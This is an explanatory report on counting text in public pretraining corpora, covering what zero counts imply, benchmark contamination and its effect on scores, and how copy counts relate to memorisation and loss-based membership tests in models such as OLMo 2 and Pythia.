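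The ratio between the two counts varied just as much. OLMo-mix had about 0.44 times as many copies as the Pile for a sentence at the tenth percentile and 12 times as many for one at the ninetieth, a spread of about 27-fold. OLMo-mix is also about 12 times the size of the Pile, so multiplying the Pile count by 12 would overestimate the OLMo-mix count for roughly nine sentences in ten. At the tenth percentile, the estimate would be about 27 times the actual count.

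Most of this variation was between books, so checking more sentences from the same novel would not average it out. The corpora agreed better on twelve famous lines, such as the openings of well-known novels. All twelve had more copies in OLMo-mix, and the ratio varied only sixfold. A proxy corpus is therefore safer for judging whether a closed model's training data contains a famous quotation than for estimating how often it contains an ordinary page of the same book. These are English literary sentences, and other kinds of text may vary more or less between corpora.

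When a model's pretraining data is unavailable, a study can still search whatever training data is public. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* does this for assistants built on Meta's Llama 3. It lists no pretraining corpus for them and searches only their post-training data, which is open. A hit there is in data the assistant was trained on, but it doesn't show whether the text also occurs in the trillions of tokens used for pretraining.

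## What a count of zero shows

A hit proves that a string is in the corpus, but a zero proves much less because a lower bound of zero is true of every text, including text that the corpus contains in another form. Researchers still rely on zeros, for example to argue that a model wrote a sentence itself rather than copying it from its training data. Before treating a zero as evidence that the text is absent, they have to rule out its other possible causes.

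### Six explanations, cheapest check first

1. The request failed. The infini-gram documentation tells users to look for an "error" field in every reply before reading anything else, and to retry failed requests. A program that skips this step and treats a missing count as 0 records an outage as an absence.
2. The query was malformed. It may contain a stray line break or a typing error. A compound query can also return zero because of sampling, so its "approx" field has to be false. Probability queries return 0 if the context occurs but the last token never follows it, and −1 if the context itself is missing.
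3. The tokens do not match. "Processing" is a single token in the Llama 2 tokenizer, so the cut-off query "natural language process" finds none of the occurrences of "natural language processing". Token numbers from one tokenizer also stand for different text in another, and the Pile's validation set has separate indexes for Llama 2 and GPT-2 tokens.
4. The string is too long. Copies of a long passage often differ somewhere, so the searcher shortens the string until it has hits.
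5. The corpus has a reworded version. Soft matching can reveal some of these, and *SoftMatcha 2* found benchmark questions in training corpora that exact search had missed.
6. The text is absent. A searcher can reach this explanation only by ruling out the other five, and it applies only to the indexed corpus.

A zero also means less for a longer string. In held-out human text, Liu and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens leading up to each position that also occurs in the Pile. The median run was six tokens, so a new sentence of fifteen tokens will normally have a count of zero. But a zero for a common-sounding three-word phrase is surprising and worth checking.

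### The presence check

A presence check is a query for a string known to be in the corpus. In the September 2026 study of duplicated sentences, Nik Khah began every batch of queries with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. If that query returned zero, the program did not save the batch.

The check takes about thirty milliseconds and shows that the service and the index are working. It can't detect an outage halfway through the batch or a fault in a particular query. Repeating the check at intervals helps detect outages. It is more likely to reveal faults in the queries if the known string has about the same length and the same kinds of punctuation as the queries.

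Even a working search can return zero for text that is certainly in the corpus. In Nik Khah's samples from six novels, 747 sentences had matches in OLMo-mix and 62 had none, although OLMo-mix contains all six books. The study reports how well OLMo 2 1B predicted 13 of the 62. These were typically slightly easier for the model to predict than the sentences with matches, as they might be if it had trained on them in another form, but 13 sentences are too few to show that it had.

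Invented sentences can also turn out to be in the corpus. Nik Khah searched the index for the twelve edited famous lines and found two of them. The original lines had a median of 1,192 copies in OLMo-mix, so people had many chances to misquote them.

With only twelve lines, the share of such edits that already exist could be from 2 to 48 per cent. The result still shows that a researcher should search for an invented sentence before assuming it is new. The other ten edits had a count of zero, which rules out only those exact strings.

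### Carrying a zero over to another corpus

Someone who finds no hits in an open corpus may want to know how often the string could occur in a larger one. Suppose the string begins at each position with probability *p*, independently of all other positions. The chance of no hits in *N* positions is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

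(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *N* ≈ 3 ÷ *N*.

OLMo-mix has 4.58 trillion tokens, so the limit is 3 ÷ 4.58 ≈ 0.66 occurrences per trillion tokens. A similar corpus of 15 trillion tokens could have up to 0.66 × 15 ≈ 10 occurrences. A zero in a smaller corpus gives a weaker limit:

| Corpus with no hits | Upper limit per trillion tokens | Upper limit in 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 15.1 | 227 |
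| The Pile | 7.8 | 117 |
| RedPajama | 2.2 | 32 |
| OLMo-mix | 0.66 | 10 |

These are limits on the expected number, but the actual number can be a little higher by chance. If twelve occurrences fell at random across OLMo-mix and the larger corpus, all twelve would be in the larger corpus only 4 per cent of the time. For eleven, the chance is just over 5 per cent, so eleven is a safer limit than ten.

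Copying breaks the assumption that occurrences are independent. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) found in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* that one 64-token piece of a software licence occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. Programmers paste such notices into many files, so a corpus without those files would lack thousands of occurrences at once. If a text typically spreads in groups of 50 copies, a count of zero limits the number of groups, not occurrences. The larger corpus could then have ten groups, or 500 occurrences.

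Phrases also cluster by topic. Suppose a phrase occurs only in chemistry papers, which make up 1 per cent of OLMo-mix and 10 per cent of the larger corpus. The search then covered only 46 billion relevant tokens, while the larger corpus has 1.5 trillion relevant tokens. The limit rises from 10 to 3 × 1,500 ÷ 46 ≈ 98. For a closed model, nobody outside the company knows these shares, so the rule of 3 ÷ *N* gives no reliable limit on how often a phrase occurs in its training data.

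### Completing text that is not in the training data

Even a correct count of zero in a model's own training data does not show that the model cannot reproduce the text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) by deleting text from the training data and training again. They first trained models with 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences.

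The researchers deleted these 50-token sequences from the data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test. Their weakest filter removed only exact copies. The stricter ones removed every 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with any of the sequences. The results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model were:

| Shared run that triggers deletion | Training text kept | Deleted sequences still completed |
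|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copy) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69% | 1.1% |

After the weakest filter, an exact search for any of these sequences would return zero, yet the new model completed about 61,000 of them. The researchers searched the data for near-copies of a few of them and found some for each. One came from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, and the data still had a version with an ellipsis in place of a few words. Another was an essay advertisement that many pages repeat with a different title. After the strictest filter, the model mostly completed sequences that follow a simple rule, such as the alphabet or the ten times table, and the researchers found no case of creative generalisation.

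Many studies and developers call a text a member of the training data if it shares an n-gram of some chosen length with that data. The experiment shows why no single length works well. A length of 50 tokens excludes text that the model learned from near-copies, while a length of 5 matches so much that removing the matches for these sequences meant deleting 31 per cent of the corpus.

A developer could also evade the definition on purpose. In a second experiment, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained existing models further on up to 2,000 damaged copies of each of several texts. The texts were about 1,000 characters long and too recent to be in the models' original training data. Even when random tokens replaced about half of every copy, a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original text word for word. Cutting the text into short pieces surrounded by random tokens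 worked much less well.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, replicated the finding while retraining OLMo 2 1B from scratch on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4 per cent of the test sequences verbatim without having processed any of them in that exact form. These sequences were chosen for the experiment, and the rate for ordinary text could be far lower. But both studies show that completing a passage does not prove that the exact passage was in the model's training data. A count of zero also does not prove that the model produced the passage without a source.

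### What novelty studies infer from zeros

The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that have a count of zero in a corpus. Merrill and colleagues illustrate it with a corpus of two words, "hello" and "world", treating each letter as a token. In "lloyd", only the letter "y" is new, so the novelty of single letters is 1 in 5. For pairs of letters it is 2 in 4, for triples 2 in 3, and for runs of four 2 in 2.

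Longer n-grams are more likely to be new because one new token makes every n-gram that contains it new. Suppose a model copies a 50-token passage but changes one token near the middle. Then 10 of the passage's 41 ten-token sequences are new (24 per cent), as are 25 of its 26 sequences of 25 tokens (96 per cent).

A novelty score therefore needs a comparison with human writing. Merrill and colleagues built an index of the Pile, called Rusty-DAWG, and checked text generated by Pythia 12B against it. They found that 93 per cent of the model's ten-token sequences were new, compared with 98 per cent in human text written after the Pile was complete, so the model repeated sequences from the Pile more often than the human text did. For two-token sequences, the model's text was more novel, with 8 per cent new compared with 5 per cent in the human text.

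Whether a model looks more original than human writers can depend on which human text it is compared with. A quarter of the documents in the Pile's validation set share a 50-token sequence with its training set, even though the two sets are supposed to be separate. Pythia's output looks more original than those documents.

The result also depends on the generation settings. When Pythia always output the most likely next token, the share of new ten-token sequences fell from 93 to 69 per cent. More randomness raises novelty but can produce nonsense, which also has a count of zero. Merrill and colleagues point out that "n-gram" repeated four times does not occur in Dolma, so it counts as novel.

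Later studies therefore measured quality as well. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used sequences of four to six tokens, because almost all shorter sequences occur in the training data and hardly any longer ones do. In lines of poetry by OLMo 7B, 41 per cent of the five-token sequences were new, compared with 36 per cent in the human lines. But the model's lines scored 0.39 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human lines scored 0.63. Another language model gave these scores, which agreed moderately well with human ratings.

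Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short fiction by people and by language models. The researchers ranked the expressions by a novelty measure based on infini-gram counts. In about 91 per cent of judgments on the most novel quarter, the writers did not rate the expression as creative. For example, GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" scored high on novelty, but a writer judged that it did not fit its context. The 91 per cent figure is high partly because creative expressions were rare at every level of novelty. Novelty helped predict creativity, but a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty.

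None of these scores shows whether a model put an idea together or reworded text it was trained on. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing meanings. The method converts passages from the full pretraining data of the SmolLM models into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It finds the 100 passages closest to a model's output and scores their similarity in more detail. It then divides the score by the typical score for human text from outside the corpus, so a result above 1 means the output is closer to the training data than that human text typically is.

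By this measure, the models stayed close to their training data over much longer stretches than n-gram studies had found. Text the models wrote without a prompt was closer to the training data than their continuations of a given document. But similar meaning does not identify a source, because two people who explain the same fact will write similar passages. Davydov and colleagues warn against using the scores to identify memorised text.

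A low similarity score can also come from a mistake. One SmolLM2 model was asked what happens if you swallow gum and answered that it can block the digestive system. The answer's similarity score was 0.51. The study counted it as correct, although the reference answer says that the gum passes through. To support the claim that a model composed a sentence, a researcher needs to find no exact match in any stage of the training data, and no near-copies or paraphrases. The researcher also has to read the sentence, because both searches can find nothing when the sentence is wrong or nonsense.

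## Benchmark questions in the corpus

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models. Contamination is the presence of these questions in training data, which can let a model recall answers it could not have worked out. Since a search for a whole question would miss altered copies, researchers cut each question into short pieces, count how often each piece occurs, and combine the counts to judge whether the question is contaminated. That judgment can be wrong in either direction even when every count is exact.

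### From counts to a verdict

Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini for this in 2025. Their program takes the 50 characters that begin at each word of a question and searches for each of these strings. If *S* is the set of strings, the score of the question is

η = (number of strings in *S* with a count above zero) ÷ (number of strings in *S*).

A question is "dirty" if η is at least 80 per cent, "suspicious" if it is at least 20 but below 80 per cent, and "clean" if it is below 20 per cent. A string with one hit counts as much toward η as a string with a thousand.

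Take an invented question: "A farmer has 12 hens and each hen lays 5 eggs a week. How many eggs does the farmer collect in 3 weeks?" It has 103 characters, and 13 of its words have at least 50 characters from their first letter to the end, so there are 13 strings. The first is "A farmer has 12 hens and each hen lays 5 eggs a we". Suppose a single web page has some version of the question, and the strings occur nowhere else:

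| Version on the web page | Strings found | η | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 13 of 13 | 100% | dirty |
| "4 weeks" instead of "3 weeks" | 11 of 13 | 85% | dirty |
| "6 eggs" instead of "5 eggs" | 3 of 13 | 23% | suspicious |
| Line break between the sentences | 2 of 13 | 15% | clean |

The version with "4 weeks" has a different answer, but it still causes the question to be labeled dirty. The version with the line break is a complete copy, but the question is labeled clean because 11 of the 13 strings run across the break. The strings can also come from different pages, so a question made of stock phrases can be labeled dirty even if no page contains the whole question. The share of questions labeled dirty in a benchmark is therefore an estimate, not a lower bound.

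### Twenty-four benchmarks in four corpora

Xu and colleagues scored the test questions of 24 benchmarks, using samples of 1,000 for the larger ones. The table gives the percentage of dirty questions for nine of them:

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | February 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
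| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME-2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

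The same paper's appendix lists question counts that imply slightly different rates in a few places, such as 34.1 per cent for ARC-Challenge in DCLM-baseline and 7.6 per cent for GSM8K in the January crawl.

Some of the zeros only reflect dates. The Pile's text ends in 2020 and DCLM-baseline's in 2022, so neither could contain the questions from AIME-2024. That benchmark has 30 questions, so its 10 per cent in the January crawl is three questions. A benchmark with a zero can still have partial matches. HellaSwag has no dirty questions in DCLM-baseline, but 341 of the 1,000 sampled are suspicious.

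The SQuAD figures need a different interpretation because, for reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages, not the questions about them. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may just be a copy of the article on a site unrelated to the benchmark.

Most benchmarks have a lower rate in the January 2025 crawl than in DCLM-baseline, although newer text might be expected to contain more benchmark questions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how the corpora were built. DCLM-baseline is nearly twice as large, at 16.7 terabytes against 9.1, and was selected for quality from crawls that span a decade, so a question counts if it is on a suitable page in any one of them. The January corpus is one unfiltered snapshot, and snapshots differ a lot. SQuAD's rate rose from 2.7 to 33.0 per cent within a month while ARC-Challenge's fell from 11.9 to 4.0, so two snapshots are weak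 evidence of a trend.

### What the matching pages contain

A question without its answer is less useful to a model than a question with it. Xu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, sort the dirty questions by what the corpus contained. The percentages do not quite add up to 100:

| Content of the match | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer as in the benchmark | 72.5 | 82.6 | 58.0 |
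| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Question only | 18.1 | 10.9 | 30.2 |
| False match | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

For each question, GPT-4o-mini's input was the rarest matching string with 400 characters on either side. This excerpt would miss an answer key at the bottom of a long page or an answer in another copy, so some of the "question only" cases may have answers in the corpus. The false matches come from very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurs in a list of unrelated sentences.

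The matching AIME problems were on the website of a mathematics community that publishes the exams, and a matching GPQA question was in a blog post that quoted it as an example. Most of the GSM8K matches in the January crawl came from a dataset that pairs the questions with deliberately wrong solutions to test whether models detect the errors. Training on those pages would expose a model to the questions but not the correct answers.

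### Reworded questions

*SoftMatcha 2* applied a similar score with soft matching, which also accepts similar words and small insertions or deletions. A ten-word string counts as found if FineWeb-Edu contains a phrase with a similarity of at least 0.6 to it. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, or 13.2 per cent. Soft matching flagged another 36, of which the developers confirmed 29.

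The developers classed 18 of the 29 as the same question with small changes, often just a comma. The other 11 share a template but have different numbers. One MATH problem gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, and the corpus has the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by its solution. Some of these classifications are generous. One of the 18, a question about a law on Native American graves, matched an article on the skeleton known as Kennewick Man because both mention the law and then a problem with it. The developers did not inspect the 338 exact matches in the same way.

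The 29 questions that soft matching added to the 338 do not show that paraphrases are rare. Soft matching compares phrases word by word and in order, so it misses a question reworded with a different sentence structure. To flag a question, it would have to match 80 per cent of the question's strings.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for duplicates of benchmark problems by meaning. They computed embeddings for a 1 per cent sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, and had a language model judge the closest candidates for each test problem. A training text counted as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem. By this definition, the data had duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76 per cent of the problems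 from the programming site CodeForces. The best standard method for removing benchmark questions from training data caught only 6.5 per cent of these duplicates.

Those totals depend heavily on how a duplicate is defined. One MBPP problem, for example, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a routine exercise that any large collection of code will contain. The totals are also sensitive to errors by the judge, because one accepted candidate is enough to mark a problem. If the judge wrongly accepted one candidate in 100, about 63 per cent of problems (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) would have a false duplicate among 100 candidates, so Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs. They found that word-level search misses a large class of related text, but much of that text consists of routine programming exercises.

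### From the crawl to the training run

The rates for the Pile and DCLM-baseline are close to those in the data that Pythia and OLMo 2 trained on. The 2025 crawls are raw data, and developers who use them discard most pages and may deliberately remove benchmark questions.

Questions can also enter training data from sources outside a web crawl. At most one of HumanEval's 164 problems is dirty in any of the four corpora, yet some models can reproduce most of the 164. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models before post-training). Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep generating text after its answer. A test item that was not in the prompt counted as leaked if the model wrote out its full question, any options and the reference answer.

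| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | OpenbookQA leaked | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |

ERNIE recited HumanEval problems in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". This is hard to explain unless it trained on that exact text, although models can sometimes complete passages they did not train on. The corrected averages are rougher evidence. ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked items anyway, which would make 68.6 too low, but it may also have memorised items it did not recite, which would make 68.6 too high.

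Post-training data can also contain benchmark questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Searching a web crawl would not have revealed these copies. Ai2 has since corrected the error.

### Whether presence raises scores

The simplest way to estimate the effect of contamination is to compare a model's scores within a benchmark. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's score on the clean questions from its score on the whole benchmark and called the difference the estimated performance gain. If a model answers 80 per cent of 300 flagged questions correctly and 50 per cent of 700 clean ones, its overall score is 59 per cent and the estimated gain is 9 points.

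The results varied widely across 13 benchmarks and seven models. The largest Llama 1 model (65 billion parameters) had an estimated gain of 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On COPA and Social IQa, two tests of everyday reasoning, up to about half of the questions overlapped with training data, but no model had a measurable gain. The Pythia models also had no measurable gain on GSM8K, although up to about 90 per cent of its questions overlapped under the loosest settings.

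These comparisons cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of question difficulty. If the model in the example would have answered 65 per cent of the flagged questions correctly without any exposure, the true inflation is 0.3 × (80 − 65) = 4.5 points, half the estimate. Singh and colleagues also chose, for each model and benchmark, the threshold that gave the clearest effect, which tends to favour large estimates.

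In their comparison of search methods, they found significant gains for 54 combinations of model and benchmark using a score based on the longest single match in a question, and for between 33 and 37 using scores that add up all the matches, as η does. Requiring a match to occur more than once in the corpus missed questions with real gains, which supports counting a string as found after one hit.

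Experiments avoid the problem of question difficulty by deliberately adding the questions to the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to 10 copies barely changed the share of problems solved, but about 100 copies raised it sharply. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

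The largest model had 344 million parameters and trained on about 6.9 billion tokens. A hundred copies of the 1.4-million-token test set make up 2 per cent of that training data, which is a large share for one test set. The models also solved almost no problems without contamination, so the test could hardly detect a small benefit. Larger models may need far fewer copies to benefit.

The amount of other training text also matters. In *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), models with 1 and 8 billion parameters saw the same number of copies of inserted text, but memorised it better when they trained on 100 billion tokens than on 500 billion. Bordt and Pawelczyk also inserted benchmark answers into the training data of their OLMo 2 model. The effect grew with repetition and faded as training continued on other text, though it was still measurable at the end for answers repeated 144 times.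 The same number of copies can therefore inflate a score by different amounts, depending on the size of the corpus and when the copies appear in training.

Exposure during fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, can affect a model's answers even when the questions are reworded. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) invented 2,048 programming tasks with four options each, where the right option depended on a private fact that nobody could work out. One copy of a model trained on the facts for half of the tasks and another copy on the facts for the rest, so every task had an exposed and an unexposed result. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, and by 3.2 to 10.3 points when the tasks were paraphrased. Accuracy stayed below 36 per cent even though each fact occurred 64 times in the training data. The experiment applied the fine-tuned changes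 at less than half strength, so gains of this size would not carry over to ordinary training.

Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded questions can also improve a model's answers to questions it never trained on. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66 to about 86 per cent on both halves. When they used fewer duplicates, based on how often they had found them in Olmo 3's real data, the model scored 11.4 points higher on the unseen half than a model fine-tuned without duplicates, partly because the comparison model got worse during training. Rewritten logic puzzles barely helped or did harm.

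This result differs from the one for MATH partly because the training material was different. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the same text many times, whereas the MuSR problems came with step-by-step solutions from a stronger model, from which the trained model could learn a method as well as an answer. Counting copies of a test question does not measure how much such solutions help.

Dropping the flagged questions does not reliably repair a score. If the contaminated questions are harder than average, the remaining ones are too easy and the corrected score is still too high. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers insert some test questions a known number of times. Developers can then measure how the model behaves on questions it has certainly trained on and estimate which others it has memorised. In simulations,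 ten inserted questions were enough to calibrate a simple detector, which almost perfectly distinguished questions with 64 or more copies from unseen ones but did little better than chance on questions with a single copy. For harder questions, the correction also needs an estimate of how the model would have answered without contamination.

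## Copies of a text and traces of it in the model

Researchers use two main measurements, verbatim extraction and loss, to look for signs that a model trained on a text. A text can leave a trace in one but not in the other, so the number of copies needed in the corpus depends partly on what researchers accept as a sign.

### Verbatim extraction and loss

An extraction test checks whether a model, given the beginning of a passage from its training data, reproduces the rest. In the usual version, the model always outputs its most likely next token, so each passage is either extracted or not.

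Loss measures how well the model predicts a text that the researcher supplies in full. If the model gives the successive tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the mean loss of a text of *n* tokens is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*.

The loss *L* is measured in nats per token, and a lower loss means a better prediction. If the model picks each token at random according to these probabilities, it generates the whole text with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, which equals e^(−*nL*).

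Suppose a model gives every token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9. It passes the extraction test, with a mean loss of 0.105. If the probability of one token drops to 0.3 and a wrong token gets 0.6, the model outputs the wrong token and fails the test, but the mean loss rises only to 0.127. Much weaker traces can also show up in the loss. If training on a passage raises the probability of each token from 0.20 to 0.22, the loss falls by about 0.1, but the chance of generating all 50 tokens is still about 10⁻³³.

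The two measurements can therefore pick out different texts. Membership inference, the task of judging from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a text, usually relies on loss. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found no correlation between how well a loss-based test recognised training texts and how easily the model reproduced them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that successful extraction implies membership, but not the reverse.

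Even the first half of that rule needs a comparison with unseen text, because models can also complete predictable passages. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, 2026) asked OLMo 2 32B to continue Wikipedia passages. It reproduced 7.5 per cent of the 10-token continuations from its training data and about a quarter as many from comparable text outside it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length was ordinary prediction.

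Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a test. They score *N* unseen texts of the same kind and count the number, *k*, that score at least as high as the text in question. The p-value is (1 + *k*) ÷ (*N* + 1). If four of 999 unseen texts score at least as high, the p-value is 0.005.

For whole books, the threshold was set by comparison with a similar book outside the training data. With Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds for 50-token passages were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A probability of 10⁻²⁷ averages about 0.29 per token, which was higher than the model achieved on the unseen book. But a user would need around 10²⁷ attempts to obtain a passage with that probability, so a model's probabilities can clearly show that it was trained on a text it will in practice never output.

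### Extraction and the number of copies

The standard result on copies comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues' *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). They tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. They used a suffix array to find repeated sequences and drew 1,000 for each narrow range of copy counts, from a few copies to about 900. A sequence counted as extractable if the model, given the tokens before the last 50, reproduced those 50 exactly.

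The share of extractable sequences rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 points. The largest model reproduced 33 per cent of the sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent after 450. These percentages apply to a sample chosen to include many heavily copied texts. Carlini and colleagues put the memorised share of the whole Pile at 1 per cent or more.

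They also gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different web corpus. It completed about 6 per cent of the sequences, mostly runs of numbers, repeated tokens and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. Most of the difference must come from GPT-Neo's training data. But they did not assign copy numbers at random, and text that people copy hundreds of times, such as a licence notice, may also be inherently easier to learn than text that occurs twice.

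### Loss on sentences with known counts

Nik Khah looked for fainter traces in the September 2026 study, using loss and exact counts from infini-gram. The sentences came from three banks:

| Bank | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Famous lines | 12 | 10 one-word edits, 12 newly written sentences |
| First sample from six novels | 162 | 102 one-word edits, 13 book sentences with a count of zero |
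| Second sample from the same novels | 585 | 49 book sentences with a count of zero |

The samples skip the first and last tenth of each novel. An earlier attempt used opening lines and reached a high detection score from loss alone, because those lines are among the most quoted in English.

The detection score is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member has a lower loss than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For OLMo 2 1B, the scores were:

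| Members | Copies in OLMo-mix | Non-members | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 1–9 | edits and zero-count sentences | 0.66 |
| Ordinary sentences | 10–99 | same | 0.59 |
| Ordinary sentences | 100–999 | same | 0.57 |
| Ordinary sentences | all | same | 0.60 |
| Famous lines | median 1,192 | one-word edits | 0.83 |
| Famous lines | median 1,192 | newly written sentences | 0.94 |

The score for ordinary sentences falls slightly from the first row to the third, although the differences are within the margin of error. If copies made these sentences easier to detect, the score would rise. Leaving out the 13 zero-count sentences, whose novels the model did train on, raises every score for ordinary sentences by about 0.03 without changing the pattern.

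The last two rows have the same twelve members, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.94 comes entirely from the choice of non-members. The newly written sentences are plain modern prose, which the model predicts less well than edited lines from Dickens or Shakespeare. The 95 per cent interval for the 0.83 is wide, from 0.65 to 0.98, because there are so few lines.

### One sentence read by two models

These scores all compare different sentences, which can differ in difficulty. To avoid this, Nik Khah measured the loss on one sentence in both an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model of similar size. The two corpora often disagree about how common an ordinary sentence is, so one model has usually had more exposure than the other. The study compares two differences:

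Δloss = loss in OLMo 2 − loss in Pythia

Δcopies = ln(copies in OLMo-mix + 1) − ln(copies in the Pile + 1)

A *Moby-Dick* sentence with 100 copies in OLMo-mix and 10 in the Pile has a Δcopies of about 2.2. For a Sherlock Holmes sentence with 5 and 14 copies, it is about −0.9. If exposure lowers loss, Δcopies and Δloss should be negatively correlated.

The subtraction removes the effect of a sentence's difficulty where that effect is the same for both models. Differences between whole books remain, because one model family may predict Melville's style better for reasons unrelated to copies of the text. Nik Khah therefore compared each sentence only with others from the same novel.

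Across 747 sentences, the rank correlation was −0.084 for the pair with about 7 billion parameters and −0.065 for the pair with about 13 billion. To check whether chance could explain this, the loss differences were shuffled within each book 5,000 times. Correlations as strong as the observed ones came up in 1.6 per cent of shuffles for the smaller pair and 6.7 per cent for the larger. Squaring −0.084 gives 0.007, so differences in exposure account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in Δloss.

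The correlation would have looked far stronger without the restriction to single books. Across the six novels' medians, it was −0.94 for the smaller pair of models and −0.49 for the larger pair. Memorisation normally grows with model size, so the weaker correlation for the larger pair suggests an effect of style rather than memory, but six books are too few to decide.

### What a one-word edit measures

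Many membership tests create a non-member by changing a word in a member. In Nik Khah's first sample, 92 members have an altered version with a count of zero. The original had the lower loss in at least 92 per cent of these pairs at every model size. In the median pair, the original's loss was lower by roughly 0.4 nats per token. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, the model typically gave a token of the original one and a half times the probability of a token in the edit.

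In the 1B and 7B models, the gap was about the same for sentences with one copy as for sentences with hundreds, so it is not strong evidence of memory. The simpler explanation is that the author's word fits better than the substitute. Austen's "quite a week" is more natural English than "rather a week", whether or not a model trained on *Pride and Prejudice*. A test based only on which sentence in each pair has the lower loss would be measuring word choice, yet it would score above 0.9 here.

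### Fame and exposure above a thousand copies

For the famous lines, the gap between original and edit grew with model size, from 0.55 nats at 1B to 0.79 at 7B and 0.93 at 13B. No group of ordinary sentences had as large an increase. Memorisation is a plausible reason, since larger models memorise more and the median famous line has over a thousand copies.

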